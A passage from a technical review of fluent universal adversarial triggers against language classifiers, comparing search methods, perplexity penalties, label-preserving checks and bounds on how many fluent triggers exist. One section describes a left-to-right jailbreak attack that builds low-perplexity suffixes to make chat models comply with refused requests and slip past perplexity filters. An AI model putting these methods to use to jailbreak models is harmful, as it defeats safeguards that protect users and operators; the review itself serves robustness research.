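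For a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer, this search produced a text that begins "caches users remedies paved Sell Medical" and ends with "of" repeated more than a dozen times. The model classified it as a paraphrase of the question with at least 99% confidence. Song, Rush and Shmatikov acknowledge that the frequent-word restriction makes the text even less fluent, but the restriction lowers the perplexity.

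Ten gibberish tokens with a surprisal of 9 each have a perplexity of about 8,100. Adding twenty repeated common words after them, with a surprisal of 0.5 each, lowers the average surprisal to 3.33 and the perplexity to 28, even though the gibberish is unchanged. An attacker can use this padding to get past a program, but not past a human reader.

### Limiting and ranking the candidates

Ranking finished candidates is the easiest of the four methods. It needs no gradient from the language model, which can have a different vocabulary from the model under attack. But it can only choose from what the search has already produced, which is probably why it helped NUTS but not the Wallace attack.

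A second attack in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* gets around this by searching only for one-word triggers. It uses a collection of them to generate many candidate utterances that fit the conversation so far, then selects one based partly on how toxic it is according to classifiers. A single odd word barely reduces an utterance's fluency, so there are readable candidates to select from.

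Limiting the allowed replacements affects the search itself. Arockiaraj and colleagues tried this for universal triggers in a small study from May 2026, together with a perplexity penalty. The Wallace search proposes 100 words for each of three positions. A filter then removes the words that don't fit common patterns of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun or pronoun, verb, pronoun. The search keeps the five best partial triggers at each step instead of only one, since the strongest first word may have no suitable continuation. It ranks them by

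$$\text{classifier loss}-0.00005\times\text{perplexity}+5,$$

with GPT-2 supplying the perplexity. The 5 is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on the ranking.

The table shows a sentiment classifier's accuracy under different versions of the search. "Random" means the search drew candidate words at random instead of choosing them by gradient.

| Search | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Example trigger for positive reviews |
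|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 91.0% | 89.3% | |
| Wallace attack | 8.6% | 9.3% | sucks lifeless lifeless |
| Random, one partial trigger kept | 14.6% | 21.3% | uncreative grow miserably |
| Gradient, one partial trigger kept | 13.1% | 15.9% | boring forges faulty |
| Random, parts of speech, five kept | 22.7% | 34.8% | rapidly inadequate spaceship |
| Random, parts of speech, perplexity, five kept | 9.0% | 27.1% | next worthless misbegotten |
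| Gradient, parts of speech, perplexity, five kept | 4% | 12.1% | irredeemably disgusting garbage |

The last row shows the full method. Its triggers for negative reviews included "wondrously radiant vitality", which is also an adverb, an adjective and a noun. These phrases are much closer to English than "zoning tapping fiennes", and they are universal. Choosing candidates by gradient instead of at random clearly helped, cutting accuracy from 9.0% to 4% on positive reviews and from 27.1% to 12.1% on negative ones.

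The perplexity penalty's contribution is less clear. In the random searches, adding it made the attack stronger on both classes, although the penalty itself doesn't reward fooling the classifier. The full method also beat the unconstrained Wallace attack on positive reviews, which couldn't happen if the Wallace search always found the best trigger. Both results suggest that differences of several points come partly from luck in the search. Arockiaraj and colleagues don't report the perplexity of the finished triggers or ask people to rate them, and they don't test the gradient search with only one of the two constraints.

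Using perplexity rather than its logarithm probably weakens the penalty as well. Raising a trigger's perplexity from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.045 points to the penalty, while raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 adds 4.5. A penalty on log perplexity would increase equally in both cases. The search thus avoids the worst gibberish but only weakly favors a natural phrase over a moderately strange one. Another trigger from the full method, "Uselessly idiotic teleprompter", fits this explanation, since it has the right parts of speech but isn't a phrase anyone would write.

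The study tests only three-word triggers on one small film-review dataset, and it measures accuracy on development data. Because opinion words were not barred, the search could use plain insults and praise, which are effective against a sentiment classifier and easy to combine into a grammatical phrase. The study shows that a universal attack can be strong under these constraints when opinion words are allowed, but it gives no reason to expect the same success with neutral words or longer triggers.

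### Why replacing one token at a time struggles

The searches of Wallace and Arockiaraj fix the trigger's length and change one position at a time. This works well when the attack is the only objective, but it is much harder when the trigger must also be fluent, because a new word has to fit the words on both sides of it. Replacing a word changes the log probability at that position and at every later one, because the later words now have a different context.

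To see how much this narrows the choice, suppose that out of 20,000 words, 50 read naturally after the words on the left and 50 read naturally before the words on the right. If the two requirements were independent, we would expect 20,000 × (1/400)², or about 0.13, words to meet both. They aren't independent in real language, so the number will often be higher, but still much smaller than 50. The chosen word must also mislead the classifier.

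The search can also get stuck. Suppose it has reached "the film was good" and a better trigger would be "a dull war story". Replacing the words in order leads through "a film was good", "a dull was good" and "a dull war good". The last two are ungrammatical, and a search that accepts only improvements in the combined score may never accept them. It would have to change several words at once, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with each added word.

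Another problem is that the Wallace search uses only the gradient to shortlist 20 words. If the attacker considers likelihood only when testing those 20, the words that fit the context have probably been excluded already. For example, if 50 words out of 20,000 fit the context and the gradient ignores fluency, a shortlist of 20 contains on average 0.05 words that fit. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with *AutoDAN*, an attack on chat models. Shortlists based on attack strength alone often contained no readable token, so they used likelihood both to draw up the shortlist and to choose the final token from it.

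### Writing from left to right

If the attacker adds words only at the end, each new word has to fit only the words before it. In the example above, the attacker can choose from all 50 words that read naturally after the left-hand context and pick the one that most misleads the classifier. Scoring the candidates also takes less computation, because one pass through the language model gives the probability of every possible next word. For a word in the middle, the model has to rescore the rest of the text for each candidate.

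The "natural" variant in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* builds the text one word at a time. At each position, the language model scores every word in the vocabulary, and the attacker takes a few gradient steps to adjust those scores in favour of words that make the text more similar to the target input, as measured by the model under attack. The search then adds each of the words with the highest adjusted scores to the text so far and computes the exact combined score of similarity and log-likelihood, $(1-\beta)S+\beta\log P$. It keeps several of the best partial texts and moves on to the next position.

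The adjustment step saves a lot of computation. The similarity model has to run once for each word it scores exactly, so testing the whole vocabulary at every position would be very slow. With the adjusted scores, the search tests only words that are likely to score well with both models. The adjustment also deals with the shortlist problem, because the scores start from the language model's predictions.

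Song, Rush and Shmatikov tested their three methods on four tasks and compared them with a simple search that uses the token swap from *HotFlip* and has no fluency constraint. They kept the collisions off topic by barring the input's content words and the 500 to 2,000 other words that the model scored as most similar to the input. The table gives the share of collisions that succeeded.

| Task and measure of success | *HotFlip* search | Aggressive | Regularized | Natural |
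|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, news sentences: classified as a paraphrase | 67.3% | 97.8% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| Paraphrase, Quora questions: classified as a paraphrase | 54.8% | 97.3% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| Document retrieval: irrelevant article reaches the top 10 | 0.0% | 49.9% | 20.6% | 12.3% |
| Document retrieval: irrelevant article reaches the top 100 | 16.5% | 86.7% | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| Reply suggestion: collision ranks first of the candidates | 78.5% | 99.8% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
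| Summarization: collision ranks first in the article | 67.9% | 99.4% | 90.7% | 30.4% |

In the retrieval task, the irrelevant articles started at ranks 900 to 1,000, so reaching the top 100 is a large jump. Song, Rush and Shmatikov suggest that fluent collisions are harder to find for this task because the queries are short phrases with narrow meanings.

The natural variant beat the *HotFlip* search, which was free to produce gibberish, on every task except summarization. Some of that advantage comes from better optimization in general, since the aggressive search did better still on most tasks. Even so, an attacker who builds the trigger from left to right can use a language model in the search and still outperform a simple search that replaces words one at a time.

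The results are only loosely "natural". In reply to someone who had trained as a vet and disliked it, the search produced "then not have been an animal, or a human or a soldier but should". Each word follows plausibly from the last few, but the sentence as a whole makes no sense.

These collisions are also made for particular inputs, so changing the query means running the search again. But the same left-to-right procedure would produce a universal trigger if the attacker replaced the similarity score with the average classifier loss over many inputs.

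A search that writes from left to right can't go back and change an early word that turns out to be a bad choice. Keeping several partial texts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The search also scores each word by how well the unfinished text attacks the model, which may be a poor guide to how well the finished text will do.

### How next-token entropy shifts the balance

Some positions in a sentence give an attacker more choice of words than others. Hundreds of words would read naturally after "a film about", while "of" is almost the only natural choice after "in spite". An attacker should therefore choose freely in the first case and follow the language model in the second.

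The weighted score does this without any extra rule. Here it is applied to single words with λ = 0.5 and invented values:

| Text so far | Next word | Probability | Log probability | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a film about | love | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.1 | −1.86 |
| a film about | fire | 0.005 | −5.30 | 1.5 | **−1.15** |
| in spite | of | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.1 | **0.10** |
| in spite | fire | 0.00001 | −11.51 | 1.5 | −4.26 |

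"Fire" has the same gain in both places. Where next-token entropy is high, many words have similar log probabilities, so a moderate difference in gain determines which word is chosen. Where entropy is low, one word has a much higher log probability than the rest, and the same gain can't offset that. The search doesn't need to compute the entropy, because the spread of the log probabilities already reflects it.

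A fixed limit on the allowed words doesn't adapt in this way. If the attacker allows only words with a probability above 0.01, they exclude "fire" after "a film about", although it reads well there. If they allow the 50 most likely words at every position, nearly all of them are wrong after "in spite". This is one reason to combine a shortlist with the weighted score, as Song, Rush and Shmatikov did.

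Zhu and colleagues illustrate this effect with their own attack by comparing the five top-ranked tokens before and after adding the attack score. Only one of the original five stayed in the top five at a position with many readable continuations, compared with four at a position with few.

Zhu and colleagues' attack generates a jailbreak, a text that gets a chat model to comply with requests it has been trained to refuse. The jailbreak is a suffix placed after the user's request, and the attack builds it by adding one token at a time to the end. The suffixes were universal in that the search averaged the attack score over 25 harmful requests, and the researchers then tested each suffix on 25 new ones. For comparison, they also ran GCG with an added perplexity penalty. GCG is an earlier attack that replaces tokens in a fixed-length sequence.

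| Chat model | Perplexity, replacement with penalty | Perplexity, left to right | Success, replacement with penalty | Success, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1,143 | 12 | 86.9% | 88.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 287 | 42 | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 484 | 63 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

The success rates are for new requests, with no filter in place. They count any reply that doesn't open with a standard refusal as a success, a method that Zhu and colleagues found overstates success by about 10% on Vicuna-7B. The Pythia rates are weak evidence that the suffixes work, because that model already complied with 84% of the requests without any suffix. All three models date from 2023 and were far less capable than current chat models.

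At about the same success rate, the left-to-right suffixes had 7 to 95 times lower perplexity. Part of the gap on Vicuna-7B may arise because Zhu and colleagues computed perplexity with Vicuna-13B, a larger model of the same family. A different penalty weight probably wouldn't have fixed the replacement search, since they tried a range of weights and no run combined a high success rate with low perplexity.

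However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing from left to right. The replacement search used perplexity only to choose among tokens that the gradient had already shortlisted, while the left-to-right search also used it to draw up the shortlist. The left-to-right suffixes could also grow much longer, which gives an attacker more chances to find one that works. Running a replacement search that also used perplexity to draw up its shortlist, with suffixes of the same length, would show how much of the gap is due to writing from left to right.

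## Does a fluent trigger fool the model or change the right answer?

The searches described so far use a language model's probabilities to make a trigger natural, and they count every changed prediction as a success. But a text can be highly probable even if nobody would write it, and if the trigger changes what the input means, the classifier's new answer may be correct.

### Four properties that can come apart

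"Natural" can mean that a trigger has low perplexity, that it is grammatical, that it is plausible enough for a person who reads it in an input to suspect nothing, or that it preserves the label, so the correct answer is the same with or without it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) makes a similar division for attacks that edit a single input, with separate constraints on meaning, grammar and suspicion.

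Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that text is grammatical or plausible. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a story about unicorns in the Andes by searching for the most probable text, and it soon repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs, even if its words were drawn at random, which explains why padding a text with "of" lowers its perplexity. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), when a model always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, found the same problem in attacks on chat models. A search that rewarded predictable text produced strings that a model scored as fluent but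 that people would see as nonsense or repetition.

People don't write the most probable text, so an attacker who wants to pass for a person shouldn't push perplexity as low as possible. Holtzman and colleagues argue that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text. *Mirostat* (Varshney, 2020) cites evidence that readers prefer a middle range, between repetitive text at low perplexity and incoherent text at high perplexity.

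Ordinary text can also have high perplexity. Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, measured an average perplexity of 11.92 for short factual claims that nobody had attacked, with a standard deviation of 45.92. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a spread that wide means that a few harmless claims scored far above the rest. A language model trained mostly on everyday English would probably also give high perplexity to chemical notation or a sentence that switches into Danish, even if the intended readers would find it normal.

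A grammatical text may still be implausible. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the example of a Shakespearean synonym in an academic paper. An edit that preserves the correct label can also make a text look strange. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a test that adds statements such as "and false is not true" to the second sentence of an inference pair. Such a tautology can't change the correct answer, but no one would write it there.

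### When the new prediction may be correct

In the inference task, the classifier judges the second sentence, the hypothesis, against the first, the premise. The trigger becomes part of the hypothesis. The table shows what the correct label becomes if we read the trigger and the hypothesis as one statement.

| Label without trigger | Trigger adds a claim that the premise leaves open | Trigger adds a claim that the premise rules out | Trigger negates the hypothesis |
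|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Neutral | Usually neutral | Contradiction | Usually neutral |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction | Usually entailment |

Adding a trigger is most likely to change the right answer for entailment pairs, because almost any new claim makes the original label wrong. Song and colleagues found that the ESIM classifier's accuracy on these pairs was 0.06% with "he was jailed" added and 0.03% with "a man stabbed his son". As with the trigger about women taking a photo, hardly any premise supports either claim, so even a perfect reader would score close to zero against the original labels.

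"The man drowned in hospital and died in", their eight-word trigger for neutral pairs, changes the right answer for some premises and fools the model for others. If the premise describes a man playing a guitar, and both sentences are about the same scene, a hypothesis in which the man has drowned contradicts the premise, so a classifier that switches from "neutral" to "contradiction" is correct. If the premise is about two women at a market, the drowned man is another unsupported detail, and the same switch is an error. The classifier's accuracy of 3.26% with this trigger counts both cases as errors, and nobody has measured how many there are of each.

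Contradiction pairs are the safest to test on because adding another claim doesn't remove an existing conflict between the hypothesis and the premise. So when the trigger "he likes to inspire creativity" roughly halved accuracy on these pairs, nearly all the new errors were mistakes by the model rather than changes in the right answer.

Changes to the right answer can't explain all the failures on entailment pairs either. Wallace and colleagues tried single words that are strongly associated with the contradiction label in the training data. Adding "no" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, though a reader might accept "no" as negating the hypothesis. Adding "tv" cut it to 1.45% without negating the hypothesis or making a claim, so the classifier must have been reacting to the word's association with the contradiction label.

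Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, measured how much of a trigger's damage any added word would cause. They found one-word universal triggers on ESIM, then tested those triggers and words drawn at random from the dataset on ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained model.

| Correct label before the attack | No added word | Random word | Universal trigger |
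|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.23% | 71.20% | 25.78% |
| Neutral | 86.70% | 83.98% | 25.76% |
| Contradiction | 91.06% | 91.57% | 83.63% |

A random word substantially reduced accuracy only on entailment pairs, as expected from the reasoning above, and the model's answer changed to "neutral" on most of the pairs affected. This accounts for 19 of the 64 points of accuracy lost to the universal triggers in that class. Some of the other 45 points may also reflect a change in the right answer. In one of the printed errors, the premise describes a woman buying food from a street vendor, and the hypothesis is "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside". The model answered "contradiction", and many people might too.

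Verma and Agarwal then trained the model further on 6,000 examples, half of them with triggers and all with their original labels. Accuracy on attacked entailment pairs rose to 90.13%. They take this as a sign that the model had unlearned a false association. But if "nobody" does negate some of those hypotheses, the training also taught the model to ignore a negation.

Sentiment classifiers raise the same problem when the trigger contains an opinion. A review that opens with "irredeemably disgusting garbage", one of the triggers from Arockiaraj and colleagues, and then praises the film is at best mixed, and a reader could reasonably call it negative. Barring a list of opinion words helps, but the list can miss some. When Song and colleagues reran the Wallace search with such a list, it still returned "vividly riveting soar" as a trigger for negative reviews.

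Other sentiment triggers are much less likely to have changed the right answer. "Combined energy efficiency" expresses no view of any film, yet it cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%. A person who read it before a complaint about the acting would be puzzled but would still know that the review was negative.

Asking people to label the attacked texts could settle the unclear cases, but neither Wallace and colleagues nor Song and colleagues report doing this. The crowd workers in Song and colleagues' study judged only whether a text was natural.

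Asking people to relabel altered texts suggests that some attacks made for one input change the right answer. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people reviews in which one of nine attacks had replaced some words and fooled a sentiment classifier. The participants gave 71.86% of these texts their original label. They gave only 88.78% of the unaltered reviews the label in the dataset, so the attacks account for about 17 points of disagreement, not the full 28. For two of the attacks, people agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing between two labels, while for four others they agreed about as often as on unaltered text.

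Wang and colleagues applied a stricter test to 14 kinds of attack on several tasks. They kept an example only if at least four of five annotators agreed on a label and that label matched the original. About 90% of the automatically generated examples failed, including texts that had become ambiguous as well as those whose label had changed. Most of these attacks edit the input's own words. A universal trigger leaves those words alone, so its rates may be quite different.

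### A fact-checking attack designed to keep the label

Atanasova and colleagues designed their attack to address this objection. They attacked a fact-checking model, a 125-million-parameter version of the pretrained language model RoBERTa. It takes a claim and some evidence, and classifies the evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it, or not giving enough information. The claims come from FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a standard dataset for this task.

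The first experiment used the Wallace search, limited to one-word triggers at the front of the claim, to find triggers for each of the six possible label changes. It worked best at making supported claims look refuted, with triggers such as "nothing" and "nobody". Eight of the 18 top triggers, three for each label change, were negation words. Putting "none" in front of a true claim can make it false, in which case "refuted" is the correct label.

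To discourage such words, they added a second model, trained to score how similar two sentences are in meaning on a scale up to 5. The new search also minimizes a loss $\mathcal{L}'$, which is lowest when the claim with the trigger gets the top similarity score against the original claim. If $a$ is the current trigger word, the search looks for the word $w$ that minimizes

$$(e_w-e_a)^{\top}\nabla_{e_a}\mathcal{L}+(o_w-o_a)^{\top}\nabla_{o_a}\mathcal{L}'.$$

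The first term is the token-swap estimate from the Wallace search, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the fact-checking model's loss for the wrong label the attacker wants. The second term is the same estimate for the similarity model, which has its own embeddings $o$. Atanasova and colleagues scaled both losses from 0 to 1 and gave them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, because with equal weights the search tended to keep its starting token. Adding the similarity model increased the search time from 29 to 169 minutes.

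The results are F1 scores. For each label, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct, recall is the share of claims with that label that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean, with 1 being perfect. The table gives averages over the ten best triggers for each direction. An unmodified claim compared with itself gets a similarity score of about 5.14, slightly above the nominal maximum.

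| Direction | F1, no trigger | F1, attack only | Similarity, attack only | F1, with similarity term | Similarity, with similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported to refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 4.27 | 0.702 | 4.63 |
| Supported to not enough info | 0.938 | 0.611 | 4.50 | 0.717 | 4.72 |
| Refuted to supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 4.74 | 0.778 | 4.81 |
| Refuted to not enough info | 0.846 | 0.715 | 4.80 | 0.779 | 4.86 |
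| Not enough info to refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 4.38 | 0.780 | 4.89 |
| Not enough info to supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 4.83 | 0.821 | 4.80 |
| All | 0.866 | 0.602 | 4.59 | 0.763 | 4.79 |

Across all directions, the similarity term reduced the attack's effect by about 60%, from 0.264 to 0.103. The effect fell most where the original attack had been strongest, in making supported claims look refuted. In the last direction, the attack stopped working altogether. Much of the original attack's strength had evidently come from changing what the claims meant. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes these triggers as keeping claims grammatical and coherent, and as particularly effective at turning "supported" into "refuted". The triggers are also most likely to have changed the correct answer in that direction.

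The similarity term also allowed some triggers that change a claim's meaning. Of the triggers it allowed for making supported claims look refuted, "never" was the strongest and cut F1 to 0.048, while the next two, "every" and "didn", left it at 0.637 and 0.719. "Always", which cut F1 to 0.299 in another direction, can also make a supported claim go beyond the evidence. The similarity model gave claims with "never" an average score of 4.27, though negating a claim can reverse its truth value without changing any other word. "Investors" is a better candidate for a real error, because it left similarity at 4.92 and cut F1 on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.696.

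Perplexity didn't reveal any of this. It averaged 11.92 for untouched claims, 12.96 with triggers from the plain attack and 12.97 with triggers from the attack that included the similarity term. Supported claims with "only" in front had a lower average perplexity (11.66) than the same claims without it (12.22), although "only" cut F1 to 0.014. A single word has little effect on a claim's average surprisal, even when it changes the meaning a lot.

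### Writing a new claim around the trigger words

A stray word at the front of a claim still looks odd, so Atanasova and colleagues used GPT-2 to write new claims that contain the triggers. They trained it on FEVER examples that paired the evidence with a list of five words, one from the real claim and four chosen at random. The model learned to pick a word that fits and build a claim around it. For the attack, they replaced the list with five trigger words. They kept a claim only if it contained a trigger and a separate inference model agreed that it had the intended label.

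GPT-2 wrote "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" when given a list that included "major" and evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean. The fact-checking model misclassified this claim. Other claims are grammatical but strange, such as "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region". The trigger words are universal, but GPT-2 writes each claim for one piece of evidence, so the fluent text is not a universal trigger.

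Two annotators then rated each claim's quality from 1 to 5 and gave it a label, and a third person decided the disputed labels. Each version of the search had 156 claims.

| | Plain attack triggers | Triggers found with similarity term |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 4.33 | 4.63 |
| F1 of intended labels against human labels | 0.566 | 0.607 |
| F1 of the fact-checking model against human labels | 0.534 | 0.635 |

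The last row is more convincing than the scores for one-word triggers because it compares the model's answers with labels that people gave to the attacked text. The model's F1 on the original claims was 0.866, so it fell by 27% with the similarity term. The paper gives the fall as 23.8%, which doesn't match its own scores. The human labels were needed because, as the middle row shows, the claims often didn't have the label that GPT-2 was supposed to give them, even after the automatic check.

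Still, the human labels aren't very reliable. Agreement between the first two annotators was only 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the model's "errors" are probably defensible. The claims may also be hard because GPT-2 wrote them. Atanasova and colleagues don't test claims that GPT-2 built around ordinary words instead of triggers, so we can't tell how much of the fall the triggers caused.

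### What a sound test needs

The most important check is to have people label the attacked text without seeing the original label. If $y_t$ is the label they give to the input with the trigger in place, the error rate to report is

$$P\big(F([t;x])\neq y_t\big).$$

Suppose a trigger is added to 100 entailment pairs, and the classifier still answers "entailment" on 10 of them, so its accuracy against the old labels is 10%. People decide that 60 of the pairs are no longer entailed. The classifier gives the correct new label on 55 of those 60 and is right on 10 of the 40 that are still entailed, so its accuracy against the corrected labels is 65%.

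People should label the unaltered texts too, as they did for Dyrmishi and colleagues, because they don't always agree with a dataset's labels even on unchanged text. Asking them whether the trigger preserves the meaning is not a good substitute for asking for a label, because a universal trigger adds new text and so nearly always changes the meaning somewhat, even if the right answer stays the same. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends the question about meaning for attacks that replace words, with an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 to pass.

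The test also needs random fluent phrases of the same length as the trigger. Their average effect shows how any added text affects the classifier, and the best of many shows what an attacker could achieve by luck. Besides random phrases, Song and colleagues tried 256 strings of random words. The best of these reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.00%, so attacking that class required neither fluent text nor a gradient search.

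Finally, fluency and validity need separate scores. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) explains that FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition to attack fact-checking systems, measured an attack's strength only on claims that met the organizers' guidelines. The winning entry, described in *TMLab* (2019), caused errors 78.80% of the time. Judges accepted 84.81% of its claims, and multiplying the two gave a final score of 66.83%. The combined score is useful for ranking attacks, but it doesn't show why claims were rejected. Most of the entry's rejected claims had grammatical mistakes, which matter if the attacker has to get past a reader but don't make the system's answer correct, as a wrong label would.

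## How much attack strength does fluency cost?

Even when people have confirmed that a fluent trigger causes real errors, a gibberish trigger might have caused more. A simple argument sets a limit on what fluency can do for an attacker. Let $T$ be the set of all triggers of a given length, $S$ the fluent ones among them, and $A(t)$ the strength of trigger $t$ under whatever objective the attacker uses. Then

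$$\max_{t\in S}A(t)\;\le\;\max_{t\in T}A(t),$$

because every fluent trigger is also in $T$. Restricting the search to fluent triggers can't raise the best attainable value of the same objective. At best it costs nothing, if the strongest trigger happens to be fluent.

Yet some attacks have become stronger after researchers added a fluency constraint. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which is about the best possible trigger. Researchers test the trigger their search found, often on a different model or task from the one used in the search.

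### How a constraint can appear to help

No practical search is sure to find the best trigger. The difference in strength between an unconstrained attack and a fluent one is therefore

$$\text{cost of the constraint}+\text{shortfall of the fluent search}-\text{shortfall of the unconstrained search},$$

where a shortfall is the distance between the trigger a search found and the best one it could have found. Suppose that the strongest trigger of any kind makes a classifier err on 95% of inputs, and the strongest fluent one on 90%. If the unconstrained search finds a trigger that works on 80% and the fluent search finds one that works on 85%, fluency seems to have gained the attacker five percentage points, though the constraint costs five.

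The Wallace search can miss the best trigger even when the trigger is a single word and an attacker could simply test the whole vocabulary. Arockiaraj and colleagues looked for a word that would make an inference classifier label neutral pairs as contradictions. The Wallace search found "cats", which cut the classifier's accuracy on those pairs to 2.6%. A cruder method, which took one small step along the gradient and picked the nearest word, found "cat", which cut accuracy to 0.5%. The search has far more chances to miss the best trigger when it needs three words. That may be why their constrained search did better than the Wallace search on positive film reviews but worse on negative ones.

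The other explanation is transfer. In *LinkPrompt*, Xu and Wang (2024) studied universal triggers against classifiers that the attacker never sees. The attacker has only RoBERTa-large, the pretrained model that other people used to build the classifiers, and searches for a trigger that makes it fail to fill in hidden words in ordinary text. Xu and Wang then tested the triggers on classifiers for six tasks, including movie sentiment, news topics and fake reviews.

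The search minimizes an attack loss plus $\alpha$ times a fluency loss, so setting $\alpha$ to zero gives an earlier attack with no fluency constraint. With five-token triggers, some positive values of $\alpha$ gave a higher success rate on the classifiers than $\alpha=0$, but larger values lowered it. A gibberish trigger may exploit quirks of RoBERTa that disappear with fine-tuning, and the fluency term may steer the search away from some of them. But Xu and Wang tried several values of $\alpha$ on six tasks, so some of the improvements over $\alpha=0$ may be due to chance.

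Their fluency term is also unusual because it averages the tokens' probabilities instead of their log probabilities. In a five-token trigger, the first token doesn't count because nothing in the trigger precedes it. Raising one of the other four tokens from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9 improves the average by 0.1. Raising another from 0.00001 to 0.01 improves it by only 0.0025, even though this lowers the perplexity much more. So the search can score well on this term with one or two very predictable tokens and leave the others improbable.

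The fluency term can also change which kind of trigger the search finds. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, universal triggers against DialoGPT, a small chat model from before 2022, had an average perplexity of about 10 million under GPT-2. Adding log probability to the objective lowered it to about 10,000. The new triggers provoked toxic replies more often according to two of three toxicity classifiers, and less often according to the third. The paper attributes the increase to the more probable triggers being more toxic themselves, which tends to draw a toxic reply. Human raters found the two attacks about equally effective, with toxic replies around 20% of the time. Unaltered conversations had a perplexity of about 39, so even the new triggers were far from fluent. At most, the experiment shows that avoiding the worst gibberish barely weakened the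 attack on DialoGPT.

### How many fluent triggers can there be?

A rough way to judge the constraint is to count the triggers that satisfy it. Fix a language model and a length of $n$ tokens. If a sequence has perplexity $P$ or less, its probability is at least $P^{-n}$, by the definition of perplexity. The probabilities of all sequences of that length sum to one. If more than $P^n$ of them had a probability of at least $P^{-n}$, the sum would exceed one. So

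$$\#\{\text{sequences of }n\text{ tokens with perplexity}\le P\}\;\le\;P^{n}.$$

This holds for any language model that gives probabilities to whole sequences in this way, whatever its quality.

To use the bound, we need a realistic value for $P$. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) reports that 12-token excerpts from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, have an average surprisal of 3.7 under the language model Pythia-12B. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, so a limit of 50 is close to the middle of ordinary text. The standard deviation is 1.1, so an excerpt two standard deviations above the average has a perplexity of about 365, which a more tolerant limit would also allow.

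The table compares the bound with the number of all possible sequences for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Length | Perplexity of 50 or less | Perplexity of 365 or less | All sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | at most 125,000 | at most 49 million | 33 trillion |
| 8 tokens | at most 39 trillion | at most about 10²⁰ | about 10³⁶ |
| 20 tokens | at most about 10³⁴ | at most about 10⁵¹ | about 10⁹⁰ |

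At a perplexity limit of 50, each extra token multiplies the maximum number of fluent triggers by 50 and the number of all triggers by 32,000. The fluent share therefore shrinks quickly, to below one in 10⁵⁶ at 20 tokens, but the number of fluent triggers still grows very large. Eight fluent tokens could offer as many choices as three unrestricted ones, so an attacker can make up for the restriction with a longer trigger. At three tokens, there are so few fluent sequences that an attacker could test them all. If none worked, that would rule out fluent triggers of that length for that language model and limit.

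The true number of sequences under the perplexity limit of 50 is lower than the bound, because very predictable sequences take up more than an equal share of the total probability. A three-token phrase with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of 0.001, which equals the combined probability of 125 phrases with a perplexity of 50. Many of the sequences under the limit also won't read naturally.

More importantly, we can't infer from the bound how many of the fluent triggers work. If one fluent sequence in a million fools the classifier on most inputs, we'd expect at most 0.125 working triggers of three tokens, and possibly as many as 10²⁸ of twenty. If the share is zero, longer triggers don't help. And if the classifier reacts strongly to a single common word, even the 125,000 three-token sequences are more than enough to find one that works.

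A readable trigger may keep a larger share of its attack strength when a model can fail in several ways. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper about finding texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model, points out that attacks on a model's behavior can succeed through several mechanisms. If an attacker doesn't care which mechanism a trigger uses, at least one is more likely to work in readable text. Only experiments can show how much strength the attacker loses.

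### Why two published attacks are hard to compare

Comparing the success rates of a gibberish attack and a fluent attack from the literature usually doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the two differ in their search methods as well as their constraints. NUTS, for example, was weaker than the Wallace attack on most classes of input, but it adjusts a generator's noise vector while the Wallace attack swaps tokens, so the gap reflects both the fluency constraint and the quality of the two searches.

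In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) made this criticism of attacks that replace words in a single input. They noted that papers proposing a new search often also change the allowed replacements, so nobody can tell which change raised the success rate. They therefore ran each search under three fixed sets of rules. Each set has its own source of replacement words and its own similarity tests, and all three require the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one. The table shows success rates for part of the experiment, on 1,000 Yelp reviews and a BERT sentiment classifier.

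| Search | GloVe rules | WordNet rules | HowNet rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% |
| Best single replacement each time | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| Beam search, eight texts kept | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% |
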